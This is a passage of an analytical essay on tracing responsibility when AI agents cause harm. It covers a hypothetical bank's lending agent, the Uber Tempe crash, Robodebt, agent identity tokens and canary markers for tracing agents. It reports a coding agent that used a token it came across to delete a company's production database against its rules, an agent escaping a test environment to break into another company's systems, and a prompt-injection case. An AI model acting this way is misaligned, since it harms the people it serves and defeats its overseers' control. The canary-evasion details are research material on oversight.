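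Crane gives more weight to what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Live Science points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation. The explanation could still be correct, since a wrong guess about staging fits the facts. But the agent wrote it after the event, in reply to an angry customer, and would probably have written something apologetic whatever the cause. A log of the commands and approvals would be much stronger evidence.

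Cooper's word "rogue" comes close to Nissenbaum's third barrier, blaming the computer. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, objects to this way of talking. Ferguson said in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of control, the audit trails later showed it doing what people had told it to do. PocketOS does not fit this description very well, because nobody told the agent to delete anything and its written rules forbade it. Brinsa observes that the agent broke its rules but never exceeded the access people had handed it. "Handed" is a little inaccurate, since the agent found the token in an unrelated file, but people had created the token and left it where the agent could find it.

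*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility in such a chain by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. By that standard, Railway bears a large share. It already offered a safer version of the same command in its dashboard and needed only a few days to add it to the API. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data somewhere else, which would have cost little. Anthropic knew that its model sometimes used tokens it came across, and disclosed this in the model's system card, but it had no control over where PocketOS kept its tokens. The card also reported that the model was more cautious than its predecessor in tests involving destructive actions, including the deletion of data volumes, so a customer who read it could have felt reassured as well as warned. Cursor's share is hard to judge without knowing about the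 approval.

None of these choices would have destroyed the database alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can occur that no single organisation's controls can address. The PocketOS incident was simpler, with only one agent involved. Railway could have prevented the immediate loss by itself with the delay it later introduced, and so could PocketOS by keeping the token away from the agent.

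### The person nearest the accident

When a chain of suppliers is hard to see, the person who was present when things went wrong is still easy to find. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for what it did, despite having had only limited control over it, and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. Pryce is in this position because her name is on the list of files and the name of Ostrand's engineer is not.

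The best-known case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when an Uber test car hit her. The car was driving itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but waited another second, because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent unnecessary emergency braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep it from interfering with Uber's own system.

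The board nevertheless gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road. She had been looking at her phone for about a third of the trip, and the board thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators poorly and failing to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, had crossed outside a crosswalk.

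Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The Tempe case supports Elish only in part. Vasquez had more control than the idea of a crumple zone suggests, because she could have looked up and braked, and watching the road was her job. Blaming her for looking at a phone seems fair. But it seems unfair that she alone faced prosecution, when Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people are known to do badly and had removed two safeguards that might have made up for a lapse. Accident investigators and prosecutors look for different things, which helps explain why the board found many contributors and the criminal case had one defendant.

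### Whether reviewers catch errors

Companies often say that a human checks the machine's decisions, but the experimental evidence on how well people do this is mostly discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either, presumably because people could tell when to ignore the AI.

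Training does not seem to be enough to keep reviewers from accepting an AI's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. That group scored about 73%, against 85% for the other doctors. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, and presumably many did, but some of the errors still affected their diagnoses. The study is small and used written cases, so the size of the effect in a hospital could be quite different.

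The design of a review task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people suggestions from an AI system to check. Participants who had to correct each suggestion they marked as wrong put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark them. A bank may create the same incentive if it requires staff to justify in writing each refusal they reverse, but not those they let stand. In the same study, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

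Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of requests for permission. Most of these requests may be harmless, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. But someone who has clicked "approve" hundreds of times without a bad result has little reason to read the next request closely.

The loan case has the same difficulty. The harder version of the agent uses the wrong person's record in 1 of every 20,000 applications. If Pryce reviews 100 applications a day, she will encounter such a record about once every 200 working days. Even if she opened every file, it would be unrealistic to expect her to stay alert for an error she might never have seen before, whereas a computer can compare two dates every time.

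Human review can still be useful, but this suggests that Larkfield should have software compare the dates and send Pryce only the files in which they differ. She would then have few files to read and a reason to suspect each one, and she could telephone Moss, which the software cannot do. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that directing people's attention in this way can work (Hernström et al., 2025). The trial included more than 105,000 women, half of whom had their scans read in the usual way by two radiologists. For the other half, an AI system first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, guided by the system's marks. The radiologists in that group found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer readings to do, with no significant increase in false alarms. The trial compared whole ways of working, so it does not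 show how often a radiologist corrected the AI, but it is good evidence that people and software can do better together when the work is divided thoughtfully between them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

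Pryce would meet only some of these conditions. She has the authority to reverse any refusal. But if she was taught in Larkfield's training that the agent always compares dates of birth, she does not understand its limitations, and she cannot discover the mistake from a list of names and scores. Neither article specifies how many files she may have to review in an hour. "Support" arguably includes enough time, since authority to reverse a decision is little use to someone who has 30 seconds to consider it.

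### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong on a much larger scale, without any machine learning. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to find people who had supposedly received too much in welfare benefits. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly across the 26 fortnights of the year, although benefits depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight. Take someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The average is

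$$\frac{13\times 2000+13\times 0}{26}=1000,$$

so the system would treat that person as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when the true figure was zero. The government then demanded the money back unless the person could prove otherwise, often with payslips that were several years old. Before the scheme, officials had looked into such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers. Robodebt removed most of that work, and most of the people who might have noticed that the sums were wrong.

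The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Her report is most useful here for its account of who knew what:

- In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation.
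- In early 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet stated that it would not. The commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the advice had changed. He rejects the finding.
- Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew that the proposal could mislead Cabinet, according to the commission, and did not correct it.
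- In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so the issue did not reach a higher level of the tribunal, which publishes its decisions.
- In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version.

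Robodebt was a case of the problem of many hands, and quite a few of the people involved knew something was wrong. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that this problem makes it harder to correct failures as well as to assign blame, and Robodebt supports his argument. The lawyers had given their advice and had no power to stop the scheme. Managers could assume that somebody more senior had dealt with the legal question, and Morrison argued that he was entitled to rely on his officials. Anyone who has worked for part of a year can follow the arithmetic above, so seeing the flaw did not require understanding a complex algorithm.

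The records eventually helped the victims get more compensation. In 2021 the court approved a settlement in which the government repaid what it had wrongly collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. After the royal commission, the victims' lawyers returned to court with its evidence of what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Individual officials faced lighter consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Campbell was one of them, but she had already left the public service, and the commission had no power to penalise former staff.

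## Tracing an action to the person or company behind it

Moss knows whom to ask about his refusal because Larkfield's name is on the letter. Other people can describe what an agent did but can't tell who was running it. For example, a website's owner may find that something copied 10,000 pages overnight, or a woman may learn that the suitor who messaged her for months was software.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's actions are hard to trace to the person or company behind them because different parties hold the evidence. The victim has the messages or network traffic. The vendor that hosts the agent's language model has a log of each session and the customer account it belongs to. Neither can match its records to the other's. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that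 hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed that something had gone wrong in one of its evaluations. The attack's source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human hackers are also hard to trace, and that in a single case investigators can use payment records and court orders to find the culprit. They worry more about volume, since one operator can run many agents at once and every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations.

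### Addresses, accounts and model names

Most people would start tracing an action with the IP address, the number assigned to an internet connection. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that these addresses can change and that several users may share one. Of the 30 deployed agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only seven have published stable names and address ranges that a website could check. Six look to a website like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

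An account may help identify who is behind an action, because somebody had to open it, but some accounts lead only to a pseudonym, and people often give an agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency, warns that a company may then struggle to distinguish the agent from its user, and that a fixed API key does not prove who is using it, since anyone who has the key can use it. Railway could tell that the command to delete the database came with PocketOS's token, but the command would have looked the same from an employee, an agent or a thief.

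A website can also work out which product is visiting. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a site with five small tasks and recorded how each visitor connected, clicked and moved the mouse. Their classifier used these traces to distinguish six types of agent from one another, from people and from older web crawlers with 100% accuracy, but the result comes from one site that the researchers controlled. The classifier also identifies only the product, so a visitor identified as Claude could be working for any of Anthropic's customers.

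Agents could identify themselves to the websites they visit, but some sites would then block them or show them a different page. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 10,000 popular sites with an ordinary browser and with an otherwise identical one that called itself ChatGPT-User. The self-declared agent got the same page on 74% of sites, got a different page on 5% and was refused on 21%. When a vendor's real agent requested the refused pages from an address the vendor had published, it received 77% of them. Sites evidently admit an agent more often when they can check its name.

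A website can check which agent sent a request if the request carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Of the 30 agents in the index, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Its signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT Agent but doesn't identify the customer who sent it.

### Identifiers and registers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and history. It compares the identifier to the tail number that links an aircraft to its maintenance records. An identifier can also link an instance to the one that created it. If Larkfield's lending agent started a helper for each application, an investigator who found one faulty helper could find its parent and then the other helpers.

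Tracing an action through an agent's identifier works only if whoever runs the agent attaches the identifier and the services it visits ask for it and keep it. Identifiers can be stolen, and Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use them to single out a particular agent and its user.

An identifier can't show who is behind an action until somebody connects it to a person or company. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding and compare it to the licensing of cars. The registrar checks who the owner is, then links the owner to the agent or its actions. Unlike IEEE's proposed register of systems, a register of instances could lead to whoever was running a particular copy at a particular time.

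A register is reliable only if its entries are checked, and a fraudster may register under a false name or not register at all. Claims about an agent's good conduct need especially careful checking. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Registration is easier inside a company, which can refuse to run an unregistered agent. NIST expects more trouble with consumers' agents, because the businesses those agents deal with have little or no control over them.

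### Signed permission

Someone who lets a calendar app read their airline bookings is probably using OAuth, a standard that gives the app a limited token instead of the user's password. OAuth was not designed for AI agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), agents that use it unchanged either reuse the user's own token or hold a key that grants too much access, and both destroy accountability. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token that identifies both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that received it.

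South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, work this out in detail. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or an employer's own system, and registers the agent there. Three tokens then travel with the agent:

- The user's ID token, which the identity provider signs, identifies the person. At Larkfield this might be Pryce.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent instance and can describe its abilities and limitations.
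- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires.

Larkfield's database would check the token's signatures, expiry date and permission before opening a credit file. If Pryce had authorised the agent to read files and draft letters, but not to send refusals, and the bank's mail system also checked tokens, it would have rejected the letter to Moss.

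The AI vendor could instead write the customer's name into each request, but South and colleagues consider that insufficient because the recipient cannot verify the name. They suggest that vendors act as identity providers, or work with one, and register each agent automatically when a customer creates it.

The scheme depends on services enforcing the limits and on users stating them clearly. South and colleagues advise restricting which resources an agent can reach, since "this database" is easier to define than "this task". They would let a language model translate a user's instructions into formal rules, but the user has to review the rules and may miss a mistake. As with other approvals, Pryce's signature would not prove that she had read or understood what she signed.

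A token also records what the agent was permitted to do, not how it used that permission. Permission to search credit histories covers a search by name alone as well as one that includes the date of birth, so the agent was fully authorised when it retrieved the wrong Daniel Moss's record. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes newer schemes that tie authority to a specific call or operation. Such a scheme would have limited what the agent could do with PocketOS's token, but it would not have helped Moss.

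### The link that goes missing

An agent's request may pass through several programs. Suppose the lending agent looks up credit histories through a search service that other agents at Larkfield also use. While the lending agent is handling Moss's application, a collections agent searches for the other Daniel Moss, who defaulted. Both requests reach the service within the same second. The table shows what each log would contain about the lending agent's request.

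| Call | Log of the last caller only | Log of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Loan website to lending agent | Loan website | Loan website, application 4471 |
| Lending agent to search service | Lending agent | Loan website, lending agent, application 4471 |
| Search service to credit database | Search service (link to the lending agent lost) | Loan website, lending agent, search service, application 4471 |

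Suppose the database returned one man's record for one search and the other man's for the other. Either both agents received the right record or both received the wrong one. If the database records only the last caller, its log is the same in both cases. The search service's log may not help either, because the service may not have passed on the requests in the order it received them.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to keep the link between an action and the person or company behind it. OAuth already lets a program exchange the token it received for a new one that it uses to call the next program. The new token can list earlier callers, but they "remain informational only", according to an April version of the proposal, and no common rules exist for preserving or checking the list.

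Under the proposal, a workflow gets an identifier at the start and keeps it through every exchange. A program joins the chain only when it calls the next program, not when it receives a token. The companies can choose to show each recipient the whole chain, part of it or only the last caller. The identifier remains even if only the last caller is shown, so an auditor with access to all the logs could match the entries. The simpler versions rely on the server that issues the tokens to report the chain accurately, while the stronger ones also have each program sign a proof of its own step.

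Someone has to keep those proofs, and every company along the way has to support the scheme. The scheme also has no rules for workflows that split and later merge, as an agent's work often does. The June draft expires on 17 December 2026. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a related model, ARIA, which records each handover between agents as a separate link that others can verify.

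These schemes are easiest to introduce inside one organisation. Reid and colleagues point out that the open internet has no central authority to impose them. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agent identity drew over 600 formal responses, so there is plenty of interest, but there is no agreed standard yet.

### Planting a marker

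An agent that sets out to defraud people will not carry an honest identifier. Chocron and colleagues therefore designed a method that needs no help from the agent or its operator. Investigators place a canary, a distinctive marker, where the agent will read it. Most agents send what they read to a language model on a vendor's computers, so the marker should end up in the vendor's logs.

Suppose that after his refusal Moss starts getting messages from a "loan adviser" who wants a fee in advance. He reports them to the police, who act as the authorised party in the protocol:

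1. The police take over Moss's side of the conversation and mention an invented case number, QX-48817-BD. They note the time, 10:42.
2. They send the marker to each participating vendor and ask for a search of the sessions between 10:40 and 10:44.
3. Each vendor checks that the request is legitimate and searches its own logs. The police see none of the unrelated conversations.
4. One vendor finds the marker in a session, and its records link the session to an account. The vendor can warn or suspend the customer, or give the police the details under the appropriate legal process.

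If the police cannot take the place of someone the agent is in contact with, they have to predict where it will go next and leave the marker there. If they guess wrong, the agent never reads the marker.

An exact code works well against an operator who is merely careless. In the tests, the researchers recovered every reference code they had put into a conversation and every random identifier they had planted in a hacking exercise. On web pages, the software that prepares text for an agent sometimes removed the marker, but the most durable visible markers survived more than 60% of the time even when a language model extracted the text.

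An operator can destroy the codes by rewording incoming text before the model receives it. In that case, Chocron and colleagues instead use properties of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Many conversations involve an angry caller, so no single property identifies a session. The investigators secretly pick several properties from a longer list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain enough of them.

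The researchers tested this on synthetic conversations, real web pages and an agent that attempted 15 hacking exercises. They planted five properties each time and required three to match for the conversations and four for the web pages and the agent.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 1.5% |
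| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 3.6% |

Operators who know the list of possible properties can reduce detection further. Rewriting aimed at that list lowered detection to 71% in the hacking exercises and 19% in conversations, though it stayed at 94% for web pages. In a separate test on conversations with nine planted properties, such rewriting also removed over a quarter of the names and numbers that the agent might have needed, and the vendor still found 85% of marked sessions.

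The false matches are the bigger worry, because a vendor searches many sessions to find one. If 10,000 conversations were active in the four-minute window, the expected number of wrong matches would be

$$10{,}000\times 0.015=150.$$

The right session would be one of about 151 matches. A stricter setting, with nine properties planted and six required, reduces the false matches to about 20 but misses the right session about a fifth of the time. The police could plant a fresh set the next day and look for accounts that match twice. That would leave about two innocent accounts if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, since a customer whose conversations naturally resemble the marked ones could match again. Chocron and colleagues rightly present the result as a list of leads.

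The detection rates may also be somewhat inflated. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more text to work with. The tests did not use a vendor's real logs.

The method's main limit is that it works only if a vendor hosts the model and keeps logs. It can't trace someone who runs a model on their own computers. This gap may be smaller than it looks for now, because criminals also want the capable models that vendors host. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly 30 targets.

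### The case for anonymity

If every agent carried its owner's identity, Ostrand could find an engineer who used one to send a journalist evidence that the company's lending agent confuses people with the same name. Chan and colleagues accept that losing anonymity could deter whistleblowers, endanger people and discourage unusual ideas, and they doubt that identity binding suits every use of agents.

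Their main reply is that a link to a person doesn't have to be public. Other drivers can read a car's number plate without learning the owner's name. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the identities of agents' owners and disclose them only to authorised parties, much as internet providers give customers' details to criminal investigators. A credential could also confirm that a real person is responsible for the agent without revealing that person's identity.

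This answers much of the objection, but it moves the risk to the intermediary. Its files could leak, and a government could demand them for bad reasons. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to ask and under what conditions, which is what the engineer would most want to know. South and colleagues add that an identity provider could follow an agent from one service to the next. Separate pseudonyms for each service, or credentials that disclose only what the service needs, would reduce the tracking but make the system more complicated.

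The canary protocol avoids a universal register, since nobody has to identify themselves in advance. But the vendor has to keep everyone's sessions for a time and be able to search them by topic and mood, which would also be useful for surveillance. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to authenticate, limit and record the requests. Even if every request is honest, the 150 false matches would be real customers whose accounts might be reviewed.

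The case for identification seems strongest where an agent has power over other people. Larkfield has no good reason to refuse loans anonymously, and Moss needs to know who refused him. The case seems weakest for a private person's agent that reads public web pages. For most agents in between, disclosure on request is a reasonable compromise if an independent body, such as a court, must authorise each request.

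### Knowing who is not knowing whose fault

At PocketOS, the token identified the customer, but the companies still disagreed about who was to blame. An identified operator may also be a victim. Chocron and colleagues describe an agent that reads a hidden instruction on a web page and starts sending data to an attacker. The session belongs to the operator's account, but the attacker caused the theft. Similarly, tracing a stolen key identifies its owner, not the thief.

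Signed delegation could also make it easier to blame the wrong person. If Pryce's signature is on the delegation token, it cryptographically links every refusal to her, although she chose neither the agent nor the way it searches. That would put her in Elish's moral crumple zone. Larkfield could avoid some of this by recording which manager approved the agent's use as well as who supervised it that day.

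If every link were intact, an investigator could trace the wrong record from the database back through the search service, the lending agent and Pryce to Larkfield. The chain would not show why the agent could search without a date of birth, because Ostrand and Larkfield had decided that before Moss applied.

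## Records made while a system is designed and programmed

Suppose the agent's log shows a search for "Daniel Moss" with no date of birth. An engineer at Ostrand may have forgotten the date. Ostrand may have left it out on purpose, because some old credit files have no date of birth and a stricter search would miss them. Or the specification may have required the date, and a later code change removed it by accident. The log would look the same in each case. To find out which happened, an inquiry needs design records, the documents and data trails that people make while they specify, train, program and test a system.

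These records can show what the designers intended, which risks they knew about, which alternatives they rejected and who approved the release. The inquiry into the Ariane 5 rocket needed this kind of information because flight data could show that a software routine had crashed, but not why it was still running. Kroll explains that the routine had no purpose after lift-off, and that the designers had left it running in case of a brief delay to the launch.

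### What IEEE would register

The register that IEEE proposed would hold nine kinds of information about each system. After Moss's refusal, each could answer a different question.

| Entry | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Did Ostrand build the agent to refuse people, or only to sort applications for staff? |
| Training data and environment | Did the scoring tool learn from borrowers like Moss? |
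| Sensors and real-world data sources | Which database does the agent search, and do all its files have a date of birth? |
| Algorithms | Does the search need an exact match, or does it take the closest one? |
| Process graphs (diagrams of the steps) | Does an identity check come between the search and the score? |
| Model features | Which facts about a borrower affect the score? |
| User interfaces | Could Pryce see both dates of birth on her screen? |
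| Actuators and outputs | Can the agent send a refusal, or only draft one? |
| Optimisation goals, loss functions and reward functions | How did the designers weigh a wrongful refusal against a bad loan? |

The last entry can explain a lot of refusals. Suppose the designers treated a bad loan as five times as costly as turning away a good borrower. If $p$ is the chance that an applicant will default, refusing is then the cheaper choice whenever

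$$5p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\tfrac{1}{6}.$$

With equal costs the threshold would be one half, so an applicant with a 20% risk of default would get the loan. A log might contain the threshold, but it would not show who chose the number five or why.

IEEE's list has no entry for known risks, test results or the people who approved the system. The list also describes a system only in general terms, even though Ostrand may change the agent every week.

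### From a requirement to a line of code

Kroll describes how engineers usually make sure that a system follows a rule. They write the rule down as requirements, build the system to match, verify that it does match, and validate that the requirements capture what people actually wanted. Requirements tracing links these steps. Ostrand's records might run as follows:

1. Requirement 31 states that the agent may use a credit file only if both the name and the date of birth match the application.
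2. A change to the search code adds both conditions and cites requirement 31.
3. Test 31 uses two invented customers, both called Anna Reid, with different dates of birth. The agent has to retrieve the right file for each.
4. A report dated 12 April states that version 2.3 passed the test. The test manager has signed it.

An investigator can follow the links in either direction. Starting from the search code, they may find requirement 31, or find that nobody wrote such a requirement. Verification would catch code that ignored the date of birth when the requirement included it. If the requirement itself mentioned only the name, the code could pass every test and still retrieve the wrong man's file, and only validation would catch the mistake.

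Version history helps when the code has changed since a decision was made. Software such as Git stores each saved change, called a commit, with an author, a date and a message. If Larkfield knows which version it was running on the morning of the refusal, Ostrand can recover that exact code and find the commit that removed the date of birth. The history contains the reason for the change only if somebody wrote it down.

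### Datasheets, model cards and risk registers

A trained model has learned its rules from data, so tracing its code explains little about them. Researchers therefore designed documents that describe the data and the model. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) describes the two best-known forms. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, which covers why and how people collected a dataset, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, and how they intend to use, distribute and maintain it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. It covers a model's intended use, training and evaluation data, performance for different groups, ethical considerations and caveats. A card for the scoring tool might have included a warning that the tool doesn't check whether the credit file belongs to the applicant, so Larkfield would have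 known that somebody else had to check.

Developers should also record how they measured success. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of an American tool for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white ones. Its developers argued that it was fair because people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. In practice, no tool could satisfy both definitions of fairness in that setting. A record of which definition the developers chose would let other people challenge the choice, though it would not settle the argument.

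A risk register lists what might go wrong, how likely and how serious each problem would be, what the team did about it and who is responsible for it. Ostrand's might include the entry "agent retrieves a namesake's file; unlikely; serious; accepted for version 2.3". If a manager's name appeared beside "accepted", the company could not later claim that nobody knew about the risk. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their registers vague.

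### What Annex IV requires

Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring apply, Ostrand will need technical documentation that meets Annex IV of the act. The annex has nine points, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the act:

1. a general description of the system, including its purpose, version, links to other software and instructions for use;
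2. a detailed account of its design, training data, development and testing;
3. its capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy for particular groups, the unintended outcomes that the developer can foresee and the human oversight it needs;
4. why the performance measures suit the system;
5. the risk management system;
6. changes the developer has made over the system's lifetime;
7. the technical standards it follows, or what the developer did instead;
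8. the declaration that the system complies with EU law;
9. the plan for monitoring it after release.

The second point matters most for Moss. It covers the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs the developer made to meet the act's requirements. It also requires test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Ostrand's reason for searching by name should therefore be in the file. But the annex doesn't explicitly require a list of rejected alternatives, so an option that nobody regarded as a trade-off could go unrecorded.

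For credit scoring, the developer normally checks its own documentation, without an outside assessor. Someone must sign the declaration of compliance and give their name and position. This identifies a person who vouched for the system, but perhaps not the person who decided how it should search.

### Reviewability

Annex IV covers Ostrand's work, but not the decision by Larkfield's managers to let the agent refuse people without a second check. Cobbe and colleagues want records to cover such decisions too. They propose that automated decision-making be reviewable, meaning that records of its technical and human parts allow someone to assess the whole process.

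They take the idea from English administrative law. When a court reviews a public body's decision, it usually examines how the body reached the decision, not whether the decision was right. The body must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and the information must be accurate. A refusal based on another man's credit file would fail that test, and the court could see why without understanding the scoring model. Larkfield is a private bank, so these standards don't bind it. Cobbe and colleagues borrow only the approach, which they divide into four stages.

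| Stage | Steps | A useful record in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Minutes of the meeting at which Larkfield decided to let the agent refuse people |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Ostrand's reasons for choosing the borrowers in its training data |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The training slides that told Pryce the agent compares dates of birth |
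| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What the bank sent Moss after he complained, and when |

Companies hide some of this information deliberately, but people also fail to keep records because they don't realise anyone will need them, which Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity. Training slides are an example, since whoever made them probably didn't think of them as evidence. Written procedures also differ from what staff do each day, so reviewers need records of actual use, including the system's logs.

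Cobbe and colleagues suggest keeping records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people likely to ask for them, rather than recording everything, because large collections threaten privacy and are hard to search. However, a company has to judge relevance before it knows what will go wrong. It seems sensible to keep most minutes, contracts and training material, which take up little space, and to be more selective about records that contain customers' personal data.

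### Working back from the refusal

An investigator could start with the refusal letter and work back through the score, the credit file and the search to the version of the code that ran the search. The investigator would use that version to find Ostrand's requirements and test reports, and then the person who approved the release. At Larkfield, the investigator would look for records of the bank's own trial of the agent before the agent went live.

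To show that Ostrand had tested name matching, a report would need to include applicants who share a name with somebody else. A large test on ordinary applications is much weaker evidence. The harder version of the agent retrieves the wrong file for 1 in 20,000 ordinary applications, so the chance that a test on 2,000 of them would produce even one wrong file is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{20000}\right)^{2000}\approx 9.5\%.$$

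If every applicant in the test shared a name with a defaulter, the agent would retrieve a wrong file once in 1,000 applications, and the chance of seeing at least one wrong file in 2,000 applications would be about 86%. An investigator can therefore conclude little from a report of "2,000 applications, no wrong files" without knowing who the applicants were.

If there is no such report, Ostrand may never have run the test, or it may have run the test and not kept the result. How much the absence proves depends on the company's habits. Suppose the investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that Ostrand did or did not test name matching. If Ostrand keeps reports of 95% of its tests, the chance that it ran this one falls to

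$$\frac{0.5\times 0.05}{0.5\times 0.05+0.5}\approx 4.8\%.$$

If it keeps only 40% of them, the chance is still 37.5%. Careless record-keeping thus gives a company a better excuse. A legal duty to keep signed test reports removes much of that advantage, because a missing report is then itself a fault.

### When an AI wrote the code

The commit that removed the date of birth may have an engineer's name on it even though an AI wrote the change. Anthropic reported in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that engineers increasingly "direct and review" the work. Montoro (2026) notes in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus does not define a contribution or specify how much of the code goes into use without human edits.

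The prospectus also reports that engineers contributed, on average, over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute at least 4,500. Someone reading all of them in an eight-hour day would have about six seconds per line. Claude helps review code as well as write it, so people may not need to read every line, but a person's approval is then weaker evidence that they understood the code.

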